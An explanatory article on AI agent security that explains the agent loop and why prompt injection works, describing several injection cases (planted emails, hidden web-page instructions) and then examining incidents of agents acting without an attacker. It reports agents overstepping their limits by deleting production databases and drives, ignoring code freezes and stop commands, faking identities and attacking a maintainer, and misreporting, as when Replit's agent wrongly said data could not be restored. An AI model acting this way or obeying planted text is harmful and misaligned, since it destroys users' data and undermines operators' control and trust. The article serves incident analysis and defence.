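# Rogue-agent incidents and prompt-injection tests as evidence about the security of AI agents

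## AI agents, prompt injection and the kinds of evidence about them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can also edit files, send messages, buy goods or delete a database. Companies now sell agents for programming, office work and web browsing, and recorded failures have accumulated as well. In some cases, an attacker planted text that the agent obeyed, which security researchers call prompt injection. In others, there was no attacker, and the agent did damage while working on its user's task.

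People often cite rogue-agent incidents and prompt-injection tests together as proof that AI agents are dangerous. They prove more or less depending on what led the agent to act and how many other agents did similar work without trouble.

### How an agent works

The model in an AI agent acts on the outside world only through ordinary software, which carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents are built around the same loop. The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive, which contains the developer's general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out any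 requested action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of another request. One message from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Everything the agent reads during a task becomes part of the prompt. A web page it opened at the third step is still there at the fortieth, unless the software has shortened the conversation.

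The permissions granted by the operator (the person or company running the agent) determine what a tool call can reach. Codex's prompt includes a message about its sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. The message lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it should ask the user first. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin points out, so the same agent can be tightly confined in one tool and barely confined in another. A model can also disregard a limit that exists only in the prompt, whereas it cannot get past software that reliably refuses the call.

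### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query them. Attackers found in the 1990s that they could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no such separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page all arrive in that sequence. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.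 OpenAI has conceded much the same about its browser agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

Developers use markers in the prompt to show which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give some sources more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a classifier to recognise each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. With correct labels, the classifier scored the reasoning as reasoning at 85%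 on average. The average score was still 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as text from the user.

That case study used one conversation and one model, though the researchers report similar results on others, including for user-like text inside a tool's output. They attribute this to models judging who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. If so, the labels guide the model but don't reliably separate one speaker from another, and a web page that sounds like the user can gain some of the user's authority.

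Prompt injection takes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a code file.

The direct form of prompt injection became known first. Jon Cefalu reported a case to OpenAI in May 2022, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The programmer Simon Willison named it that September, when he wrote about examples by Riley Goodside. In the first, Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an order to ignore the translation and print a joke phrase, and the model printed the phrase. Willison explained in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that programmers were building products this way, by joining a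 fixed instruction to whatever a user typed. He hoped at first for a fix like the one for SQL injection, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling that extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that instructions on a web page, hidden from human viewers, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They also foresaw attacks on assistants that can read and send email. Indirect injection is more worrying for agents than direct injection because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to place text where the agent will read it.

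### From a planted sentence to an action

Suppose Maria, who runs a bakery, has an email assistant that can read her inbox, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise her new mail. The software puts her request into the prompt, and the model requests a list of new messages, then opens them one at a time. One is from a stranger asking about a wedding cake. Beneath the signature, the stranger has added a line asking any assistant program handling the message to send back the bakery's staff rota.

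The software adds the whole email to the prompt, including that line, so the prompt now contains both Maria's request and the stranger's. If the model treats the stranger's request as an instruction, it generates a call to read the rota file and then a call to send a reply with the file attached. The software carries out both calls because Maria has given the assistant permission for both. The loop ends with a summary of her mail, which may not mention the rota.

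Maria did nothing wrong, and the stranger never broke into her computer. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone who lacks the model's privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. The attack could have failed at several points. The model might have treated the line as part of the email's content and mentioned it in the summary. The software might have asked Maria before sending a file to an unknown address. Or the assistant might have been unable to send anything while it was handling strangers' mail. David C favours this last design, on the principle that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges.

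OpenAI found the same kind of attack in its own security testing. As The Decoder describes it, a user asks the browser agent to write an out-of-office message, but the agent comes across a planted email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says that after an update the agent detects this attempt and asks the user what to do.

### Rogue actions and injected actions

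Now suppose that the stranger's email contained no planted line, and that the assistant sent the rota because it confused two attachments. The rota ends up in the same wrong hands. But the first version is an injected action, one that the agent took because of prompt injection, and the second is a rogue action, a harmful or unauthorised action that an agent takes without an attacker directing it. Better detection of planted text would prevent the first and do nothing about the second. Tighter permissions would help with both. (A person who sets an agent to break into somebody's computer is committing ordinary misuse, which is neither.)

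Journalists use "rogue" much more loosely. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* and Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* both apply it to an agent that posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum without permission. An employee then followed the advice and exposed data to unauthorised colleagues for about two hours. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) applies it to a model that invented several identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. Neither case involved an attacker, so both count as rogue in the narrow sense, but they have little else in common.

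Lists of risks can blur the distinction further. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a non-profit foundation for software security, lists "Agent Goal Hijack", where hidden prompts redirect an agent, separately from "Rogue Agents", which it associates with self-directed action. But Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, in its summary of the list, defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious agents". That definition would include agents compromised by an attacker, so a count of "rogue" cases based on it could include actions caused by prompt injection.

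Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objects to the word "rogue" altogether. Interviewed in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), he says that it turns bad engineering into an act of rebellion by the model and gives developers a scapegoat. Tenable has a commercial interest in the stricter controls he recommends, but he is right that the word suggests a motive, which would need separate evidence. In the narrow sense, "rogue" means only that no attacker directed the action. The cause might be a vague request, excessive permissions, a badly configured test or a goal that the model pursued too far.

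Even when there was an attacker, "prompt injection" is not a complete explanation. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that investigators look at the system's design, the circumstances in which it ran and the agent's errors in handling what it read. Maria's case involved all three. The stranger planted a line, nothing filtered it out, and the model failed to recognise whose request it was.

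### Five kinds of evidence

Here, an incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed a real person, organisation or system, or reached one without authority. Incidents are only part of the evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident in ordinary use | A deployed agent harmed a real party or reached one without authority | Has this happened in practice, and with what damage? |
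| Incident during testing | An agent under test did so | What can this agent do when its limits are loose or fail? |
| Demonstration | A researcher proved that an attack works, with no real victim | Is the attack possible against this system? |
| Controlled test | Researchers ran a set of tasks or attacks under fixed conditions | How often does it happen under those conditions? |
| Catalogue | An organisation collected and sorted known cases | What kinds of case have come to light? |

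The Meta exposure happened in ordinary use and involved real company data, so it was not an artefact of a laboratory test. But it is not evidence of how many other agents answered forum questions that week without incident.

The invented identities came from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory. The agents contacted real people, which makes this an incident even though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI had given the models internet access on purpose and lowered their safeguards. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the behaviour, stressed that the conditions were "deliberately permissive". These tests are good evidence of what the model can do with few restraints, but weaker evidence about the product customers use. Press coverage can hide this difference. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) addresses users of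 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though the incidents it attributes to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic took place during research or security evaluations.

A demonstration needs only one success. In the EchoLeak case, researchers showed that a planted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues call EchoLeak an incident, but under the OECD definition they quote, an event that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". That term is a much better fit for a flaw that researchers found and reported.

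A controlled test records how many attacks were tried as well as how many succeeded. Ye and colleagues, for example, ran 100 attacks that hid a standard injection in a web page. The injection succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on one. These figures are attack success rates, here the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The researchers supplied all the attacks, so the figures don't measure how many real web pages contain an injection.

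Catalogues collect the other kinds of evidence, and what their totals mean depends on how they sort cases. The Agent Incident Registry (2026), run by the security company Enkrypt AI, records separately whether a real party was harmed and how the case came to light, because mixing real harm with demonstrations would make the counts meaningless. It also warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

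A ranking of dangers is a different kind of evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents. Practitioners can reasonably fear a weakness that attackers have not yet used much, and few recorded incidents could also mean that few victims noticed or reported the attacks.

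### Exposure and prevalence

Exposure is the number of runs, tasks or documents in which an event could have happened. Prevalence is how often the event occurs per unit of exposure in a stated population of agents and uses. Dividing the number of events by the exposure gives an estimate of prevalence.

Ten harmful events in a hundred runs is a rate of 10%, while ten in a million runs is a rate of 0.001%. A list of incidents would show ten entries in either case. Trends in the number of incidents can mislead in the same way. If there are ten events in a million runs one year and twenty in four million the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved.

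The rate also depends on the unit counted. If each of the hundred runs contained 200 tool calls, the same ten events would amount to 10% of runs but only 0.05% of tool calls.

AISI found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, as Liu and Gold report. That rate is for particular models attempting cybersecurity challenges with lowered safeguards, so it shouldn't be applied to email assistants. Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. That is about one run in 47,000. But a run without internet access could not have reached an outside company, so the number of runs in which an incident was possible is presumably much smaller than 141,000, and the rate correspondingly higher. The count was also too low, because the AI agent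 Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

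## How to establish what an agent did and why

Investigators have to establish what happened in each case before they can count events and calculate a rate. The records that would settle this are often private, so investigators have to keep track of both the facts and the evidence for each one.

### Reconstructing a case

It helps to follow the agent's loop from the request to the result:

1. What task did the user set? The exact wording matters, because "clear out the test database" authorises a deletion and "fix the login error" doesn't.
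2. What permissions did the agent hold? This includes every password or key it could reach, even those that nobody meant it to use.
3. What did the agent read? This includes the results of earlier tool calls and the descriptions of the tools, as well as emails, web pages and files.
4. What did the agent do? The best answer is a list of tool calls with their times, including the calls that failed.
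5. What safeguards were there? Rules written in the prompt belong in a separate list from limits that the software enforced.
6. What harm followed? First reports can overstate a loss that somebody later repairs, or miss one that nobody has noticed yet.
7. Who confirms each of these answers?

People can confirm only what they were in a position to observe. The user knows what they typed. The company behind the agent may have kept the prompts and tool calls. An outside service can see a request arrive at its servers but not what led the agent to send it. Newspapers that repeat the user's account add no confirmation, however many there are. A company that admits a flaw in its own product deserves more trust on that point than one that blames a customer, because the admission goes against its interests.

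### Causes and the records that reveal them

A list of actions doesn't explain why the agent took them. To find out why, Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. Their version for agents has three classes of cause.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's general instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding (the ordinary software around the model). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors immediately precede the harmful action. An agent can overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good one badly.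 Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws in what an agent visibly writes and does, without assuming a human-like mind.

One test case for the framework is EchoLeak, the planted-email attack on Microsoft's office assistant. Public information is enough to identify a system factor, since the scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped private data from leaving, and a contextual factor, the email itself. But it isn't enough to determine which cognitive error occurred. The assistant may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help with the first error but would probably do little about the second.

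Investigators need three kinds of record to settle such questions:

- Activity logs contain the prompts, everything the agent read, its tool calls and its reasoning traces, the working text that many models write before they act.
- System documentation gives the exact model and version, the settings and any recent changes.
- Tool records show what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and what state it was in before and after.

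Many of these records help identify only one class of cause. For example, user prompts and web pages can reveal contextual factors, while a log of software changes can reveal system factors. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, investigators who can't rerun the case can find cognitive errors only in the model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, and their timestamps. Without those logs, an outsider may be able to prove that an agent deleted something but have little idea why.

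The logs may not last long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they kept no inputs or outputs.

### Testing for prompt injection

Prompt injection caused an action if an attacker's text was in the prompt when the model chose the action, the action did what that text called for, and the agent would not have taken the action without that text.

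Investigators should search the agent's log for planted instructions, because an attacker can remove them from a web page after the agent has read it. The search should also cover the descriptions of the agent's tools, because attackers can plant instructions there.

Finding planted text in what an agent read is a first step, but it doesn't show that the text caused the agent's action. For example, an agent might read a page that tells it to recommend a certain brand of shoes, and an hour later delete the wrong folder. The deletion does nothing for the shoe seller, so it is a rogue action, even though the agent had encountered an attempted injection.

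The third condition is harder to establish because it concerns something that didn't happen. Maria's email assistant sent her bakery's staff rota to a stranger after reading a line he had planted, but perhaps it often attached the wrong files and would have sent the rota anyway. An investigator could test this by restoring the inbox, removing only the planted line and running the task again. Models can behave differently from one run to the next, so one rerun proves little. If the assistant sent the rota in 14 of 20 runs with the line and only 1 of 20 without it, the line would very probably be the cause. If the figures were 14 and 13, the line would have made almost no difference, and Maria should worry about how her assistant handles attachments.

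Such a test requires the same model version, the same settings and the same tools in the same state, which outsiders rarely have. They can sometimes infer the cause from details instead. If the agent sent a file to an address that appeared only in the planted text, that text is almost certainly the cause. Without a log or such a detail, the cause is unknown, and it would be a mistake to count the case as rogue just because nobody found an attacker.

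### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the database.

Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. Railway gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the action itself, but much of the rest depends on Crane's account.

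| Question | Answer on record | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing | Crane |
| Permissions | An access token (a digital key) that covered the whole Railway account | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| Content read | A credential mismatch, meaning that some login details were wrong, and a file containing the token | Crane for the mismatch; both for the discovery of the token |
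| Action | One request to delete the volume, or storage unit, that held the live database | Crane and Abdelwahab, who print the same command |
| Duration | Nine seconds | Crane |
| Safeguards | Written rules for the agent; no confirmation step or undo for deletions by this route | Crane for the rules and the missing confirmation; both for the missing undo |
| Harm | Missing bookings and emergency work at rental firms, followed by recovery of the data | Crane for the disruption; Crane and Railway for the recovery |

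Crane writes that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the mismatch by deleting the volume. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) repeats the phrase and attributes it to him. Abdelwahab writes that the agent wasn't told to delete a database and took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway received only the request. It could check the request and the token against its own records, but had no direct view of the task or the agent's reasoning, so Abdelwahab's account doesn't independently confirm Crane's on those points. Neither account includes the original prompt or a full log.

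No account reports any text from an attacker, and the deletion didn't obviously benefit anybody. On present evidence, this was a rogue action. Finding planted instructions in a log could still change that conclusion.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that he created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned him it could also delete data, and that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, so Crane's claim about every token is too strong. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. None of the three kinds of token he describes is limited to one type of operation, such as managing domains, which is the limit Crane needed.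 A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live data, but it couldn't have managed domains on the live service.

The written safeguards were also weaker than they first appear. Crane says he had configured the project with explicit safety rules and that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions. But the rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive *git* commands. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so a deletion request to Railway fell outside the rule's wording, though it plainly violated its spirit. Crane rightly concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

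Railway could have enforced a limit, but at the time it didn't. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion sent through its API, the interface for other software, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported having deleted the wrong volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. An agent made the bad decision at PocketOS, but the lack of an undo was a risk for anyone who used the API, with or without an agent.

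How serious the harm looks depends on when the account was written. Crane wrote on the Saturday, when rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his message of 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The firms lost working time and went a few days without their recent records, but they don't appear to have lost the data permanently.

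Summaries can describe an incident at its worst and leave out the recovery. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which has an AI-generated summary, reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the recovery. In Crane's post, he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible, and by then his customers were working again, with gaps in their data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery, but it is based on three press reports and has no logs from the agent.

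### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began its reply with a rule against guessing, said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and concluded that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing". Much of the press then used the apology as its headline, as in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

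The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane's question went onto the end of the prompt, and the model generated a reply as it generates any other text. If the earlier tool calls were still in the prompt, the model could describe them accurately. But nothing in this process checks the stated reasons against the computation that produced the deletion. The model could have written an equally fluent explanation if the actual reasons had been different.

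The wording of a question can also shape an agent's explanation. Asking an agent why it destroyed a database assumes that it is at fault, and Live Science points to earlier research in which agents told users what they wanted to hear. Investigators could test for this by giving the same model the same log several times and wording the question differently each time. If the explanation changed with the wording, it would be very weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

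Reasoning traces are better evidence than an explanation the model writes after the damage, at the request of an angry customer. The model writes the traces before it acts, when the outcome isn't yet known. However, Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that leads to its answer.

The confession is still useful as a list of specific claims to check, though its sweeping admission of guilt adds nothing to them. The prompt would show whether anybody had asked for a deletion. A trace from before the deletion might contain the assumption that only staging was at risk, or it might show that the agent never considered the question. Crane says the rules in the reply are consistent with his project's rules and Cursor's published ones, which somewhat supports that part. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database,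 Debases Itself Further in Confession* reports that the punctuation and spacing are garbled in the text Crane posted, so the original log would be better evidence.

By Crane's account, Railway's chief executive at first wrote that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API, delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of tokens clearer. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to know what the model read and wrote, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery, and Live Science was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic.

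### What disclosures leave out

The PocketOS case is fairly well documented by current standards. Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. As of 30 October, the ledger contained 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of them (about 14) came with a full disclosure of the root cause, and 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that 92% of "core details" about the agents' setups, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were not fully public.

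Manifold has a commercial interest in these findings, since alarm about hidden failures is good for its business. Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Races to Rein in Rogue AI After Meta Meltdown* (2026) reports that the company sells software that tracks what agents do inside companies and alerts security staff when an agent reaches sensitive data. "Fully disclosed" is also a matter of judgement, and a strict reader will find more gaps than a lenient one. Still, the result fits what Ezell and colleagues found when they looked at EchoLeak. Some incidents do have unusually full records, such as the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face.

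The missing model version can matter a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's software had automatically switched the developer to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the damage, which may have contributed to it. Anyone trying to reproduce the failure on the model the developer originally chose would be testing the wrong one.

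Companies are also slow to report incidents. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days. The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger doesn't include incidents that are still undisclosed. By day 70, logs with a default 30-day retention period would have been gone for more than a month unless someone had saved them. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepted that a company may need time to fix a vulnerability before describing it.

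Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggests a rough model for disclosure in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known software flaws, each with its own number and description. This model would help with speed and consistency, but CVE was designed for software flaws, and an account of an agent's behaviour needs more information. EchoLeak had a CVE number, but the public advisories didn't explain why the assistant obeyed the email.

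## Deployed agents that caused damage without an attacker

PocketOS is one of several victims that lost data to agents working for them. The published accounts explain the damage without an attacker, and some include enough detail to reconstruct most of the steps. The agents failed in different ways, so no single safeguard would have prevented all the harm.

### Deletions that hit the wrong target

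Deleting files is a normal part of programming, and users routinely ask agents to clear away temporary files and outdated copies. But a command to delete a whole drive is just as valid as one to delete a single folder, and the computer has no record of which the user meant.

In late 2025, a user known as Tassos M was fixing an app in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. He needed to clear a server's cache (a store of temporary files) before restarting it, according to Windows Central. The agent instead deleted his entire D: drive, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The command also turned off Windows' confirmation prompt and bypassed the Recycle Bin.

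Tassos couldn't recover the deleted files, but he had already backed up most of them on another drive, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He posted text from the session and an 11-minute video of the damage, which is better evidence than most complaints on Reddit have. When he asked whether he had given permission for the deletion, the agent answered, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." That is only partly true, since Turbo mode had allowed the agent to delete the drive, though he hadn't asked it to. In the forum post *CRITICAL BUG*, another Antigravity user reports losing a C: drive, which normally holds Windows, on 21 July 2026, but the user's own account is the only evidence.

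OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drew similar complaints soon after its release in July 2026. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Shumer's screenshot showed the agent running a permanent-deletion command, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Shumer acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, in which the agent runs directly on the user's computer.

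Another developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol completed his task correctly and then started a cleanup he had not requested. Sol gave a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent that handles part of a job), which began deleting files from Kudish's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. He recovered from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, described the usual cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Macs and many other computers store the location of the home directory in a variable called HOME. The model tried to change HOME to refer to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. This can happen if the change applies to one command but not the next. A command meant to delete the temporary folder then deletes everything in the real home directory. Sottiaux was describing a handful of reports together,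 so his statement doesn't prove that this happened to Shumer.

A third developer, Bruno Lemos, said that Sol had cleared the tables of his live database. In his screenshot, the agent wrote that it had "mistakenly" run "destructive integration tests". Such tests check that the parts of a program work together. They often wipe the database first so that every test starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test copy.

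The loss that Alexey Grigorev suffered took more steps. He founded DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, and on 26 February 2026 he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives an unusually frank account of what followed:

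1. He put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his live course platform, to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build everything again.
3. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
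4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent to use it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform. He didn't notice.
5. The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup the way it had been going about it. It proposed Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

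The command destroyed the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. The command also deleted the automatic backups. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan that night to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

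Grigorev's account is good evidence because he gives times, describes his own mistakes and blames himself. It also shows that a small flaw in the agent's plan was enough to cause the damage. Using Terraform to remove things it had built was sensible while the state file listed only the duplicates. It became disastrous when the agent swapped the file and neither the agent nor Grigorev checked what the new one described. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a person to agree, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait for approval.

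A sandbox limited to the project folder would have protected Tassos's drive and Shumer's files. It would have helped Grigorev much less, because his database was on AWS rather than on his laptop. He needed credentials that covered only the new website, and backups that the same command couldn't delete. He has since created separate backups and switched on deletion protection, and an automated job restores a copy of the database every night to check that the backup works.

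Asking the user to confirm helps with this kind of mistake only if the software shows the actual target. Almost anyone would approve a request to "clear the temporary files", but most people would stop if it said "delete everything on drive D:". Renascence, citing a report by The Decoder, says OpenAI has updated Codex to check the target of every deletion before running it.

### Instructions that the agent lost or disregarded

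In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin told the agent to make no changes, whereas Tassos and Grigorev had both asked for a deletion of some kind. The agent then deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

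SaaStr says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. Replit also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The agent ran queries, got empty results and issued destructive commands, and nothing prevented those commands from reaching the live records.

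The claim that the agent "panicked" at the empty results comes from its answers to Lemkin's questions afterwards (Fortune, 2025), so it deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession. The deletion is much better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, a mistake that could have made the loss permanent. He seems to have believed it at first, but he later recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's beginner's guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have produced a plausible answer without the facts. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

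Within days, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database for each published app. This separation addresses the main weakness, because an agent confined to the development database can't touch customers' data even if it ignores a freeze. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true code freeze.

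In the OpenClaw case, the agent appears to have lost an instruction to wait for approval. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On 23 February 2026, she reported that it had begun rapidly deleting messages from her real inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut it down.

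Yue thinks the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary mentions the job of tidying the inbox but omits the order to wait, the model no longer has that order. A small inbox might never reach the limit, so weeks of successful tests would not have revealed the problem.

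This is a good explanation, but it is still Yue's inference. Checking whether the compacted summary included her order to wait would confirm or refute it. It doesn't explain why her orders to stop failed, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The model may have received them and kept deleting, or the software may have held them until the current job finished. Either would explain why shutting down the program worked when the messages didn't.

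Reports also differ on how much harm the agent did. TechBriefly says that it deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it "attempted" to delete emails. Yue published screenshots of the stop commands, so there is better evidence that the agent kept going than of how many emails she lost.

Repeating an instruction can help when compaction is the problem, since a recent message is less likely to be lost when the conversation is summarized, but Lemkin repeated his many times and it wasn't enough. A limit outside the prompt would have worked in both cases. An agent that only suggests deletions needs just read-only access to email. A stop button should end the program directly instead of sending the model another message.

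### A public attack after a rejection

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task marked as suitable for newcomers. Willison says the code was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

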